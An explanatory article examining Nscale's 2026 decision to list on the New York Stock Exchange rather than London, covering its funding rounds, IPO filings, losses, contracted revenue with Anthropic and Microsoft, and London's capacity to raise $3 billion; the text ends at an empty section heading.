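# Why Nscale chose New York over London for its stock market listing

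## What is Nscale, and what did it decide in September 2026?

Nscale is a London company that builds data centres and rents out the AI chips inside them. On 18 September 2026 it filed papers for an initial public offering (IPO) with the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on a stock exchange. Nscale chose the New York Stock Exchange over London. UK ministers had praised the company as a home-grown success since January 2025, and Britain was already arguing about technology companies that list their shares abroad.

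Nscale is what the trade press calls a neocloud, a newer cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips, whereas Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing of every kind. A neocloud finds a site with a large supply of electricity, builds a data centre there or takes space in someone else's, and fills it with graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models). It then signs up customers, often for years at a time. These are mostly AI developers, or bigger cloud companies that want more chips than they can install themselves. Nscale's customers include Microsoft and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Nscale prefers to call itself a "hyperscaler", a word that usually means the very largest cloud providers, but *LOBBYING REGISTRATION* (2026), from its Washington lobbyists FGS Global, describes it as a "Neocloud company".

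The industry measures data centres by the electricity they can draw, and on that measure Nscale is still small. Young (2026), in *Nscale founder Josh Payne in line for $350m payout after US float*, reports that it had 55 megawatts in service at the end of August 2026, with 7 in its own data centres and 48 rented from third parties. Deutscher (2026), in *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*, counts five running sites, in Ireland, Norway and Portugal, and eleven more projects under way.

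Much of Nscale's planned growth is in the United States. It is building in Texas and North Carolina, and its biggest project by far is Monarch, a campus of about 2,250 acres in West Virginia. Nscale plans to have 2 gigawatts of power there in the first half of 2028 and about 8 gigawatts by 2031, according to 杨 (2026), in *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%*. Its main British site is at Loughton in Essex. As of March 2026, Nscale planned to open it in the last quarter of the year with 50 megawatts, rising later to 90, according to Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding*. None of Nscale's running data centres was therefore in Britain when it filed in September.

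### From bitcoin to AI

Josh Payne, Nscale's founder and chief executive, was 32 at the time of the filing. He grew up in New South Wales and worked in a coal mine and as a manual labourer. In 2019 he set up a bitcoin company, Arkon Mining, which later became Arkon Energy. Bitcoin miners run warehouses full of computers that compete to process transactions in return for new coins. Bitcoin mines and AI data centres both depend heavily on finding cheap power and installing machines quickly.

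Arkon was a Melbourne company, as The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO* notes, with sites in Ohio and Norway. Computer Weekly's *Nscale explained* reports that Payne announced in December 2023 that Arkon had raised $110 million. The plan was mainly to add bitcoin capacity in the US, but the money was also to help launch an AI cloud service from the Norwegian data centre. Nscale came out of the AI cloud plan. Payne and Nathan Townsend, his partner at Arkon, incorporated it in the UK on 29 May 2024 and ran it as a separate business. Townsend left the board in October 2025.

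Payne was looking for a way into the public markets before Nscale existed as a company. In February 2024 Arkon began talks on a reverse merger with a shell company on Euronext Amsterdam. In a reverse merger, a private business combines with a listed company that has no real operations, and so joins the exchange without an IPO. The two sides gave up that November. The exchange comes with the shell in such a deal, so the choice of Amsterdam is weak evidence of where Payne wanted to list.

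### The money and the owners

Nscale raised its private money in four rounds and one advance, most of it within six months. According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, the first two rounds were $30 million of seed money in December 2023, before Nscale was incorporated, and a $155 million Series A a year later. (Investors letter the rounds in order, and each is usually larger than the last.) Early backers included Sandton Capital Partners, an investment firm that still holds a large stake.

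Nscale raised $1.1 billion in a Series B round in September 2025. Aker, a Norwegian industrial investment company, led the round, and Nscale named Nvidia, Nokia, Dell, Fidelity and Blue Owl among the other investors. Aker contributed $285 million in cash and land for 9.3% of the company, according to Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025). Nscale did not publish a valuation, but those two figures imply one of roughly $3 billion.

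A week later, Nscale raised another $433 million through a SAFE, a "simple agreement for future equity", under which investors pay at once and receive their shares at the next round. That round was the Series C, which Nscale (2026) announced on 9 March 2026. It raised $2 billion at a valuation of $14.6 billion. Aker and the American investment firm 8090 Industries led the round, with support from others including Nvidia, Nokia, Dell, Lenovo, Citadel and Jane Street. The $2 billion includes the October SAFE, so the new money was closer to $1.6 billion. All the rounds together raised about $3.3 billion. If the rough figure for September is right, the company's valuation had risen more than fourfold in under six months.

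Three well-known directors joined the board with the Series C: Sheryl Sandberg, former chief operating officer of Meta; Susan Decker, former president of Yahoo and a board member at Berkshire Hathaway and Costco; and Nick Clegg, who was Britain's deputy prime minister and later Meta's president of global affairs. The company's entry in the UK's Companies House register, *NSCALE GLOBAL HOLDINGS LIMITED*, dates all three appointments to 25 February 2026, the day three other directors stepped down. Clegg holds more than 900,000 shares, according to The Week's *Nscale’s $35bn IPO* (2026).

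Nscale is mostly foreign-owned, as far as public records show. The lobbying registration that FGS Global signed in July 2026 puts an Aker subsidiary's stake at 22.68%, up from 9.3% the previous autumn. Aker had since led another funding round and agreed to fold its Norwegian joint venture with Nscale into the company, which presumably explains much of the increase. Nvidia, Sandton and a trust linked to Payne each hold more than 5%. Nvidia is also Nscale's main supplier and one of its customers, and its shares carry no votes. After the IPO, every ordinary share will have one vote, so Payne will not have the extra voting power that many technology founders keep.

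### How an IPO works

A company that wants to go public first hires investment banks to advise on the timing, the exchange and the price, and to find buyers. The most senior banks, the lead bookrunners, record how many shares each investor has ordered and at what price.

Meanwhile, lawyers and accountants help the company write a registration statement, a long document with audited accounts, a description of the business and a list of risks. In the US, the company can send the SEC a confidential draft. SEC staff reply with written comments, asking, for example, for a missing figure or a clearer explanation of a risk, and the company responds with an amended draft. This can go on for several rounds. The staff check that investors will have the facts they need, but don't assess whether the shares are a good buy.

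The public sees nothing until this point. The company must publish its registration statement at least fifteen days before the roadshow, a week or two of meetings in which executives present the business to fund managers. The first public version normally leaves the price and number of shares blank because the company and its banks are still finding out what investors might pay. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NSCALE files S-1 for NYSE listing, backed by 23 underwriters* (2026) explains that those figures come in a later amendment, which is when a company publicly commits to a view of its own worth.

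During the roadshow, the banks collect orders. On the evening before trading starts, the company and the banks set a single price and decide how many shares each investor gets. The company receives its money shortly after trading begins. London follows much the same order, with the Financial Conduct Authority as the regulator.

Until that last evening, the company can wait, change the terms or call off the listing. If it calls off the listing, it loses the money it spent on fees and may damage its reputation. A public filing, including Nscale's, is therefore a detailed statement of intent.

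### Nscale's steps, October 2025 to September 2026

In October 2025 Payne told the *Financial Times* that Nscale had "public market ambitions" and hoped to act on them late in 2026. Access IPOs, a website for prospective investors in private companies, quotes the interview and adds that the choice between London and the United States was still unclear.

In January 2026, Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Is Said to Eye $2 Billion Funding Round* (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan were helping Nscale raise what became its Series C. On 3 February, Reuters' *Nvidia-backed UK AI firm Nscale hires banks for IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that the same two banks were preparing an IPO. Its sources said there was no timetable yet.

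On 17 February, two weeks after the Reuters report, Nscale gave the SEC its first confidential draft registration statement. *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) takes this date from SEC records. A company that plans to list only in London does not need to register its shares with the SEC, so Nscale was preparing an American listing at least seven months before it announced one, and before it had announced the Series C or appointed Sandberg, Decker and Clegg. The draft did not commit Nscale to an American listing or rule out a second one in London. Still, Nscale seems to have made its decision in the winter of 2025–26, between Payne's interview and mid-February, and made it public in September.

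Nscale sent the SEC amended drafts in May, June and August. On 21 August, SiliconANGLE's *AI data center builder Nscale reportedly seeking $3B IPO* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the company wanted to raise up to $3 billion on a US exchange, perhaps as early as September.

The public filing followed on 18 September. It was a Form S-1, the registration document that US domestic companies, and some foreign ones, file before selling shares. Nscale planned to list on the New York Stock Exchange under the ticker NSCL. Morgan Stanley had joined Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan at the top of the list of banks, above nineteen others. Nscale left the number of shares, the price range, the proceeds and the banks' fees blank, though press reports put the target valuation at about $35 billion. It said it would spend the money on "general corporate purposes", including data centre projects. Directors,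 executives and nearly all the existing holders were to promise not to sell for 180 days.

Nscale also disclosed in the filing that Payne received £17.2 million in 2025, just short of the highest figure in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest companies on the London market. He also stands to receive shares worth up to $350 million between 2028 and 2032 if Nscale meets certain targets. Young reports that 40% of that award depends on the share price. Like every other shareholder, Payne therefore has a personal interest in listing wherever investors will pay most.

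Nscale amended the filing in November but still left the price blank, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026). By early December, it had reportedly postponed the listing to 2027.

### The accounts in the filing

The Form S-1 gave outsiders their first proper look at the company's finances. Rijo sets out the main lines:

| | First half of 2026 | First half of 2025 | Full year 2025 | Full year 2024 |
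|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $140.6m | $10.4m | $33.0m | $19.1m |
| Cost of revenue, before depreciation | $189.6m | $7.8m | $45.6m | $12.8m |

Nscale's net loss was $1.02 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $368.9 million a year earlier. Its revenue in those six months was more than four times its revenue for all of 2025, but its net loss was still about seven times that six-month revenue.

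Delivering the service cost Nscale $49 million more than customers paid for it, even before allowing for the wear and ageing of the chips. That shortfall was only about a twentieth of the company's loss. Nscale told investors to expect more losses, because it has to pay for buildings and hardware well before customers can use them. It also reported contracts worth $103.4 billion, nearly all for capacity it has yet to switch on. Investors in the IPO would be paying for data centres that mostly do not exist yet, with very little trading history to go on.

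### Listing, domicile, headquarters and operations

People who argue about whether Nscale is "British" or is "leaving" tend to mix up four facts about a company, each of which can involve a different country.

| | What it determines | Nscale's position |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | The exchange where the shares trade, and whose market rules apply | New York (planned) |
| Domicile | The law under which the parent company exists | England and Wales |
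| Headquarters | Where the company has its head office | London |
| Operations | Where the data centres are | Ireland, Norway and Portugal now; the US and Britain among the places planned |

People have disagreed about Nscale's nationality. A UK government press release of January 2025 counted it among "our leading home-grown success stories", but around the time of its incorporation an Australian technology site had described it as Norwegian. Computer Weekly, which reported both descriptions, was sceptical of the government's because most of the directors lived abroad, most of the infrastructure was in Norway, and the parent business had started in Australia. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has nevertheless called Nscale a "national champion for the UK". Nscale's incorporation and head office in the UK support the government's description, while the Australian site was presumably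 referring to the location of the data centre.

The September filing concerned only the listing. Nscale had a good opportunity to move its domicile in May 2026, when it put a new parent company, Nscale Limited, above both the existing Nscale business and Arkon Energy in Australia. Companies preparing to sell shares in New York sometimes use such a reorganisation to place an American company at the top, but Nscale used an English one. It had existed since 22 December 2025, according to CorpSignals' *Nscale Limited*, a digest of UK register data. Before the IPO closes, Nscale Limited is to become a public limited company, the form English law requires of a company offering its shares to the public, and take the name Nscale plc.

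## What reasons has Nscale given, and does its own position support them?

The fullest explanation of Nscale's choice appeared in City AM, a London business newspaper, on 22 September 2026. In *Nscale vows stay in UK despite £35bn US stock market listing* (the figure should be in dollars), Koopman (2026) cited "a source close to the company", who said Nscale chose New York because the United States has a deeper pool of capital and because more fund managers there are specialists who understand AI infrastructure.

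A deeper pool of capital and specialist understanding are separate claims. The first means more money is available to buy shares of any kind, while the second means fund managers know how to value a company that spends billions on chips and buildings before its customers pay for them.

The source also told City AM that the choice was not a judgement on London, which remained attractive for companies with different funding needs. That is hard to reconcile with the two reasons. If American investors have more money and understand the business better, London is the worse market for Nscale, whatever it offers a smaller or less expensive business.

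All of this comes from one unnamed source. Koopman's article seems to be based on a company briefing, because it moves between the source's words and what Nscale "believes", and includes a figure for UK jobs that an outsider would struggle to know. If so, the article is a good guide to what Nscale wanted British readers to hear, but a less reliable guide to what its directors discussed.

Nobody at Nscale appears to have given these reasons, or any others, under their own name. The company declined to comment when Reuters reported in February that it had hired banks for an IPO. In September The Week quoted Payne's promise of "a fully vertically integrated platform", meaning that one company would control the whole chain from the data centre to the software. That is a reason to buy the shares whether they are listed in New York or London. When Nscale opened an office in London, Payne called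 the city "one of the world's most dynamic hubs for technology, finance and policy" and a base for reaching customers and policymakers across Europe. Payne could believe this and still think New York a better place to sell shares.

As reported in the press, the Form S-1 does not explain the choice of exchange either. 杨 describes the contracts, shareholders and planned sites in the filing but mentions no reason for the choice. The same is true of 中新经纬's *AI云服务商Nscale递交美股上市申请，上半年净亏损10.2亿美元* (2026), a Chinese digest of CNBC's report on the filing. US rules do not require companies to give a reason. They also restrict how a company can promote itself while it is registering shares, so lawyers usually tell executives to say very little. Nscale's silence is therefore normal, but it means the public cannot hold any named person to the explanation in City AM.

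### What Nscale promised Britain

In the same article, the source said that Nscale intended to keep its headquarters and domicile in the UK after the IPO, and that its ultimate parent would stay British. Koopman also reported that Nscale sees AI infrastructure as a possible British export industry, with staff in Britain building and running systems for customers abroad. The company had already created 400 to 500 UK jobs.

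The promise about domicile is the best supported, because Nscale chose an English parent company when it reorganised in May. Moving the parent abroad later would normally need shareholders' approval. The head office would be easier to move, and the source described only an intention to keep it in London.

Nscale also has a commercial reason to stay British. According to Computer Weekly, it has called itself the UK's "only full stack sovereign AI infrastructure provider". Sovereign compute is AI computing capacity that a country can rely on or control. Koopman notes that Nscale presents its British roots as an advantage when selling this capacity across Europe. European governments that worry about depending on American technology would probably be less interested if Nscale had an American parent.

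The jobs figure is harder to judge. Nscale had more than 1,000 full-time employees at the end of August, according to 中新经纬. If all the UK jobs are full-time positions at Nscale, Britain has somewhat less than half of the workforce, which is a lot for a country where the company had no running data centre. "Export" here would mean selling the work of engineers and managers in Britain, while most of the computing took place in countries such as Norway and the United States.

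Nscale's British business has become less certain since the source spoke to City AM. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* that Microsoft cancelled a UK data centre project in October.

### How American was Nscale when it chose?

Nscale's many connections to the United States make its stated reasons easier to believe, but some of those connections are too recent to explain the choice. Contracts and appointments made after its first SEC draft, dated 17 February 2026, can't have led Nscale to prepare an American listing, although it may have expected some of them.

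The table shows the main connections. Details of the filing come from Rijo, Deutscher and 杨, and the account of the 2025 board comes from Computer Weekly.

| | American connection | In place by 17 February 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Microsoft and Anthropic account for up to $88.4bn of $103.4bn in contracted revenue | Microsoft was a customer but signed more later; Anthropic signed in August |
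| Running sites | None of the five is in the US | No |
| Planned sites | Monarch would have about 8 of the 10 or so gigawatts that Nscale says it controls | Nscale was planning to expand in North America by December 2024 |
| Directors | Four of seven lived in the US in 2025 | Yes |
| Investors | Most named Series C investors are American, but the largest shareholder is Norwegian | Partly |
| Lobbying | Nscale has lobbyists in Washington | No, they registered from April |

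Microsoft and Anthropic together make up about 85% of Nscale's contracted revenue. Microsoft accounts for about three-quarters of the revenue outside the Anthropic deal. American customers were already important in February, when Reuters named Microsoft and OpenAI as sources of demand for Nscale's data centres.

It isn't obvious why this should determine where Nscale lists. Microsoft can rent chips from a company listed anywhere, and it already rents some from Nscale in Narvik, in northern Norway. The customers probably matter more for their effect on investors. American fund managers follow Microsoft closely, so they are better prepared to judge whether it will keep renting computing power and pay its bills.

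Nscale's planned capacity is mostly American, and most of that American capacity is at Monarch. The company hopes to have 8 gigawatts there, but its signed contracts are for much less. Young reports that Nscale had 1.3 gigawatts of contracted capacity in its pipeline, beyond what was already in service. Anthropic's 460 megawatts at Monarch are about a third of that. In September 2026 Nscale was not yet a mainly American operator, though it may well become one.

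The 2025 board is better evidence, because it existed before Nscale prepared its American listing. Four of its seven directors lived in the United States, two in Britain and one in Australia. People who live and work in the United States are likely to know American investors and to think of New York first, but applying this to the directors is an inference, since nobody has published what they said.

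The newer directors are weaker evidence of motive. Sandberg, Decker and Clegg joined eight days after the first draft went to the SEC. Fidji Simo, a former executive at OpenAI, Instacart and Meta, is also due to join, according to 中新经纬. The plan to list in New York may have led Nscale to recruit them, since a company that plans to sell shares to Americans has good reason to want directors whom American investors know.

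Nscale's other investors fit its stated reasons better than its largest shareholder, Aker, does. Nscale named eleven investors in its Series C, including the lead investors. Most are American, among them the trading and investment firms Citadel, Jane Street and Point72, and none is British. Aker is a Norwegian company listed in Oslo, so its nationality does not explain a preference for New York over London.

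American lenders were involved before the first draft too. City AM's *Nscale* page lists a report from 13 February, four days before the draft, of a $1.4 billion loan secured on GPUs. The loan was led by funds managed by three American firms, Pimco, Blue Owl and LuminArx. In September, The Next Web's *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026) reported that Third Point, a New York hedge fund, was set to lead a sale of convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares.

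The best support in Nscale's own history for the claim about specialist investors is that American firms repeatedly provided money when the company needed it for AI chips. But The Next Web points out that European lenders financed the Narvik project: the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, the Nordic banks DNB, Nordea and SEB, and Norway's state export finance agency. European institutions evidently understand AI data centres well enough to lend against one. However, lending to a single project with Microsoft as the customer is less risky than buying shares in the whole company, so Narvik does not show that Europeans would have bought the shares.

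No British bank or fund is named in the Series C, the February loan or the Narvik financing. British investors may have lacked the money or the expertise, as the City AM source implied, or Nscale may not have asked them.

Nscale's lobbying in Washington is weak evidence about its choice of exchange. FGS Global registered to lobby for it from 23 April 2026, two months after the first draft, on "data centers, artificial intelligence and compute". All three lobbyists on the form had worked in the House of Representatives, two of them as a member's chief of staff. The registration does not mention the listing, and a company building large data centres in the United States has reasons to want help in Congress wherever its shares trade.

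### Where Nscale's rivals trade

中新经纬 names CoreWeave and Nebius among Nscale's competitors. Both are neoclouds that trade on Nasdaq, the other large American exchange. CoreWeave, an American company, held its IPO there in March 2025. Nebius looks more like Nscale because it is European, with a Dutch parent and a head office in Amsterdam. But it inherited its Nasdaq listing from Yandex, the Russian internet group it came out of, which had listed there in 2011, rather than choosing New York as a new AI company.

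Even so, CoreWeave and Nebius give American investors something to compare Nscale with. Anyone who values either company has to estimate how long a GPU stays useful, what happens if a big customer leaves, and how much debt the company can carry, and the same questions apply to Nscale. London has no listed neocloud of similar size, so these questions would be new to more British investors. This doesn't necessarily mean Americans would pay a higher price, and the City AM source did not claim that they would.

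The argument about investors is weaker because they can buy shares abroad. A specialist fund in New York could have bought Nscale's shares in London, and British funds can buy them in New York. Still, an American listing would make the shares easier to buy for some American funds, either because their rules limit how much they can hold outside the United States or because they prefer to trade in dollars during American hours. The source did not say how many such investors Nscale had in mind, so it is hard to know how much this mattered.

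### Did Nscale seriously consider London?

There is no public evidence that Nscale seriously considered London. Access IPOs noted uncertainty after Payne's October interview, but that was an outsider's view and doesn't show that Nscale was undecided. Koopman's source compared the two markets but didn't describe any talks with the London Stock Exchange or work on a British prospectus.

The timing suggests that any contest between London and New York was short. A draft registration statement usually takes months to prepare, so Nscale's lawyers and accountants had probably started on the February draft before the end of 2025. The choice of Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan does not help settle the question, because both banks arrange IPOs in London as well as New York.

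Nscale may have compared New York and London in private, as companies often do before an IPO, and rejected London early. Or it may have always expected to list in New York and prepared an explanation when British journalists asked. The City AM account fits both possibilities equally well.

Nscale could have had other motives that the source did not mention. Shares that trade in New York are convenient for paying American staff and buying American companies, and 杨 reports that in July 2026 Nscale agreed to buy Anyscale, a San Francisco software company, for $1.65 billion. These are plausible reasons to prefer New York, but they are conjecture because Nscale has not confirmed either.

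## How much money does Nscale need, and could London have raised it?

Nscale hoped to raise up to $3 billion from its IPO, which is a lot by London's recent standards but little compared with what the company needs. Its contract with Anthropic alone calls for at least $30 billion more in debt and equity, according to *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026). The City AM source who cited America's deeper pool of capital may have meant that London would struggle to find $3 billion, or that an American listing would make it easier to raise the much larger sums Nscale needs afterwards.

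### Why the business uses so much money

A neocloud has to pay for its sites and chips long before they earn anything. Under one of Nscale's agreements with Anthropic, the service term for each batch of capacity begins only when Anthropic accepts that batch, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026). Until then, Nscale has to cover its wages and interest from other funds.

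Nscale's Monarch campus in West Virginia, including its own power plant, would cost about $71 billion, of which $47 billion is for chips, according to planning documents cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*. That covers three buildings with a combined capacity of about 1.35 gigawatts, so each megawatt would cost roughly $53 million. At the same rate, the 8 gigawatts that Nscale hopes to have there by 2031 would cost several hundred billion dollars.

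Chips also have to earn back their cost quickly, because newer models can make a GPU uncompetitive within a few years, while a building can last for decades. Nscale protects itself with "take-or-pay" contracts, under which customers pay for the capacity they reserve whether or not they use it. These contracts also make it easier to borrow, because lenders can rely on the customer's promise to pay as well as on the value of the machines.

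Nscale has only recently begun borrowing on a large scale. It owed $78.9 million at the end of 2025, $137.4 million at the end of June 2026 and $5.5 billion at the end of September, according to preliminary figures that Dina takes from the November amendment. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $307.5 million, more than half of it from the third quarter, and the net loss for the nine months was $1.69 billion. In the same document, Nscale told investors, "We will require additional capital to fund our business and support our growth."

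### What is in the $103.4 billion?

The Next Web explains that contracted revenue includes the full value of a deal from the day both sides sign it, even if the chips will not run for years. 李's *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO* gives the amounts for the two main customers, citing Bloomberg's report on the Form S-1. Subtracting those amounts from the total gives the rest.

| Customer | Contracted revenue at 31 August 2026 | Share of total |
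|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | up to $44.6bn | 43% |
| Microsoft | up to $43.8bn | 42% |
| All others | about $15.0bn | 15% |
| Total | $103.4bn | 100% |

Only $2.6 billion of this, or 2.5%, belonged to contracts already in service. Nscale had 55 megawatts running, about 4% of the 1.37 gigawatts active and contracted. It had installed 25,000 GPUs, according to Deutscher, out of 461,000 active and contracted.

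By 12 November, the active share of Nscale's contracts had grown to about 6%, or $6.4 billion out of $105.8 billion. The total had also risen slightly, even though Microsoft cancelled its project at Loughton in October.

Microsoft's $43.8 billion comes from several agreements signed since late 2025, the last of which runs to 2033. One of the smaller customers, the robot developer Figure AI, has committed to renting up to 100,000 GPUs, and Nscale is taking a stake in Figure as part of the deal. A lender would give Figure's commitment less weight than Microsoft's, because Figure is a young company that needs investment itself.

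Nscale's past sales are weak evidence of whether these customers will pay. The Chinese technology company ByteDance provided nearly three-quarters of Nscale's revenue in 2025, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by 张 in *AI数据中心泡沫将近？*. Plans can also change before a contract produces any revenue. In April 2026, OpenAI withdrew from projects with Nscale in Norway and Britain, though Microsoft took over the Norwegian one.

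Nscale has also had trouble delivering a much smaller project than Monarch. Its site at Glomfjord in northern Norway was six months late in October, 张 writes, after cooling system leaks, a fire, construction delays and problems with local rules. Only 6.4 of its planned 30 megawatts were running. Anthropic's planned capacity at Monarch is about fifteen times the total planned for Glomfjord.

If everything does get built, Nscale's contracts imply revenue of about $18 billion a year over an average of 5.7 years, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO*. Nscale told prospective investors that it could make adjusted earnings of around $13.6 billion a year, a figure it called illustrative. Adjusted earnings usually leave out interest and the falling value of equipment, which are two of the biggest costs for a business that borrows money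 to buy chips.

Much of the $103.4 billion came after Nscale's first draft in February, so the figure for the end of 2025 better reflects its needs when it chose New York. At the end of 2025, Nscale had $38.0 billion of active and contracted revenue, of which only $0.5 billion was active. It therefore already needed to raise many billions, though Anthropic has since made that need much greater.

### The Anthropic contract

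Anthropic agreed in August 2026 to rent about 460 megawatts at Monarch for six years. Aker announced the contract to the stock market without naming the customer, and Reuters then identified it as Anthropic, according to Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract*. Nscale is to install Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips in the first of the three buildings.

Two other companies had already considered the Monarch site. Microsoft signed a letter of intent in March and withdrew over the summer during a review of its data centres. Google declined after reviewing its spending plans, according to a Semafor report cited by The Next Web. Both could have had reasons unrelated to the site, but Nscale now has to finance capacity that two of the world's richest companies chose not to take.

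Once fully running, the contract would bring in about $7.4 billion a year, roughly fifty times Nscale's revenue in the first half of 2026. But if Nscale spends $30 billion to earn $44.6 billion, it would have $14.6 billion left for six years of power, staff, repairs, interest and profit. The buildings and power plant would still have value when the contract ends, while the chips would probably have lost most of theirs.

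According to 李, the contract can end if Nscale misses certain milestones or later fails to keep the computing power available to a strict standard. 张 adds that Anthropic can leave without further obligations, but does not say when. Anthropic may have that right only if Nscale misses its targets, or the contract may give it wider rights.

Rijo reports that when Nscale filed in September, it had no binding commitments for the financing that the Anthropic contract requires. Nscale needs money to meet the milestones, but lenders want to know that it will meet them before they lend. Shareholders can put in money first and take the first losses if the project fails. The IPO therefore matters more to the Monarch project than its size suggests.

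### Raising money before the IPO

In early September, Nscale was in talks to raise about $3.5 billion privately before its IPO, Jayaprakash and Mehraj (2026) reported for Reuters in *Nscale seeks about $3.5 billion pre-IPO funding, source says*. Third Point was to lead a sale of up to $1.5 billion of convertible notes, and Nvidia would provide about $2 billion more.

On 25 September Nscale announced that it had raised slightly less, $3.36 billion. It had received $2.36 billion, and Nvidia was to provide the other $1 billion in mid-November. The investors also included the American firms Apollo, Citadel and Hudson Bay Capital, and the Abu Dhabi Investment Council, according to *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point* (Stanciuc, 2026).

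The September filing disclosed $1 billion from Nvidia, but the November amendment put its commitment at $2 billion, leaving only about $1.4 billion from everyone else. Nvidia has a reason to invest that an ordinary fund lacks, because Nscale has contracted for about 194,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and will spend much of the money it raises on them. Nvidia also supports about $860 million of Nscale's lease obligations, according to 李.

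This makes the financing weaker evidence of demand from American investors than its size suggests. It also leaves Nscale dependent on Nvidia continuing to fund its own customers. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on the day Nscale filed its November amendment, and venture investors expected Nvidia to make fewer such deals, according to a report in The Information that Dina cites.

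### How the notes turn into shares

Nscale's notes are unsecured, so their holders have no claim on particular chips or buildings if the company fails to repay. When the listing completes, the notes turn into ordinary shares, or non-voting shares in Nvidia's case. The holders pay less per share than IPO investors, to compensate them for investing earlier.

Suppose an investor buys $100 million of notes that convert into shares at a 15% discount to the IPO price, and the IPO price is $20 a share. The investor converts at $17 and gets about 5.88 million shares. At the IPO price these are worth about $118 million, so the investor has made about 18% on paper. The gain is larger than the discount because it is a percentage of the $17 conversion price.

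Nscale's discount is a double-digit percentage that narrows as the company's valuation rises, up to $30 billion. The exact percentages are not public, so the table uses made-up ones. It also assumes that a $30 billion valuation corresponds to a share price of $20.

| Valuation at IPO | IPO price | Conversion price | Shares for $100m of notes | Value at IPO price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20bn (20% discount) | $13.33 | $10.67 | 9.38m | $125m |
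| $30bn (15% discount) | $20.00 | $17.00 | 5.88m | $118m |
| $35bn, if the conversion price stops rising at $30bn | $23.33 | $17.00 | 5.88m | $137m |
| $35bn, if only the discount stops changing at $30bn | $23.33 | $19.83 | 5.04m | $118m |

The last two rows reflect conflicting reports. Stanciuc writes that the conversion price stays fixed above $30 billion, which would give noteholders all the benefit of a higher IPO price. The Next Web earlier reported that the discount stops adjusting at that point, which would leave their percentage gain unchanged. Either way, noteholders receive more shares if the IPO price is low, which protects them at the expense of Nscale's existing shareholders. With a 15% discount, the whole $3.36 billion would convert into shares worth about $3.95 billion.

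Nscale sold these notes privately, without needing a stock exchange, and raised more than it hoped to raise in the IPO. Its earlier private rounds were also large, and it called its $2 billion Series C the biggest in European history (PYMNTS, *Nscale Targets $3 Billion IPO as AI Data Center Demand Soars*, 2026). Still, the noteholders were buying shares in a company about to list in New York, and some might have wanted a larger discount if it had been going to list in London.

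### Could London have raised $3 billion?

When Nscale prepared its first draft in the winter of 2025–26, its bankers would have had the IPO totals for 2024 and 2025 available. The figures below are approximate. The New York column combines the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq, and excludes shell companies that list to buy a business later.

| | London | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Raised in IPOs, 2024 | £0.8bn (about $1bn) | about $30bn |
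| Raised in IPOs, 2025 | £2bn (about $2.6bn) | a little over $40bn |
| Nscale's planned $3bn as a share of the 2025 total | about 115% | about 7% |

Nscale wanted to raise more than all of London's 2025 IPOs raised combined. One of the largest that year was the food company Princes, which raised about £400 million, less than a fifth of what Nscale wanted. In New York, an IPO of Nscale's size would have been big in an ordinary year.

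The market was much stronger by the time Nscale filed. Companies had raised $161.4 billion in IPOs in 2026 by mid-September, the most since 2021, according to Bloomberg data cited by 杨. That figure appears to be global, and Nscale's $3 billion would have been less than 2% of it.

However, London's low totals do not prove that it lacks the money, because they also depend on how many companies wanted to list there. A market that attracts few large companies will have low totals even if its investors have plenty to spend.

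London has also handled much bigger IPOs. The Russian oil company Rosneft raised more than $10 billion in London and Moscow in 2006. Glencore, the Swiss-based mining and trading group, raised about $10 billion in 2011 by listing in London and Hong Kong. The payments company Worldpay's 2015 IPO was worth over £2 billion, the online retailer THG's 2020 IPO about £1.9 billion, and the food delivery company Deliveroo's 2021 IPO about £1.5 billion.

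These figures slightly overstate how much companies have raised for themselves in London, because some of the money in an IPO can go to existing shareholders who are selling. Deliveroo received about £1 billion of the £1.5 billion raised in its IPO. Nscale wanted new money to spend on building. Glencore appears to be the last company to raise as much as $3 billion for itself in a London IPO, and it was a profitable business selling commodities that investors already understood.

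Companies already on the London market can raise more. National Grid, which owns much of Britain's electricity network, raised about £7 billion for infrastructure in 2024 by selling new shares to its existing shareholders. London investors will evidently put very large sums into construction. But unlike Nscale, National Grid has steady profits and regulators who allow it to recover its costs from customers.

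Nscale would not have had to rely on British investors either. Banks that run a large London IPO routinely sell shares to funds in the United States, Europe and the Gulf. The largest investor to commit in advance to Glencore's IPO was Aabar, an investment company from Abu Dhabi.

Nscale could probably have raised the $3 billion in London if it had offered an attractive price and sold most of the shares abroad, but that plan would have been riskier. Banks like to have orders for several times the number of shares on sale, so that they can set a firm price and don't depend on any single buyer. Much of that demand would have had to come from overseas funds, many of them American, and Nscale would have had to persuade them to buy on an exchange with no other neocloud to trade.

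Nscale was not certain to raise the money in New York either. CoreWeave sought up to about $2.7 billion in its Nasdaq IPO in March 2025 but raised $1.5 billion, after cutting the number of shares and the price. Nvidia placed a $250 million order to support the sale. Nscale knew this when it chose New York, and planned to seek more than CoreWeave had raised.

### Does the exchange matter when most of the money is borrowed?

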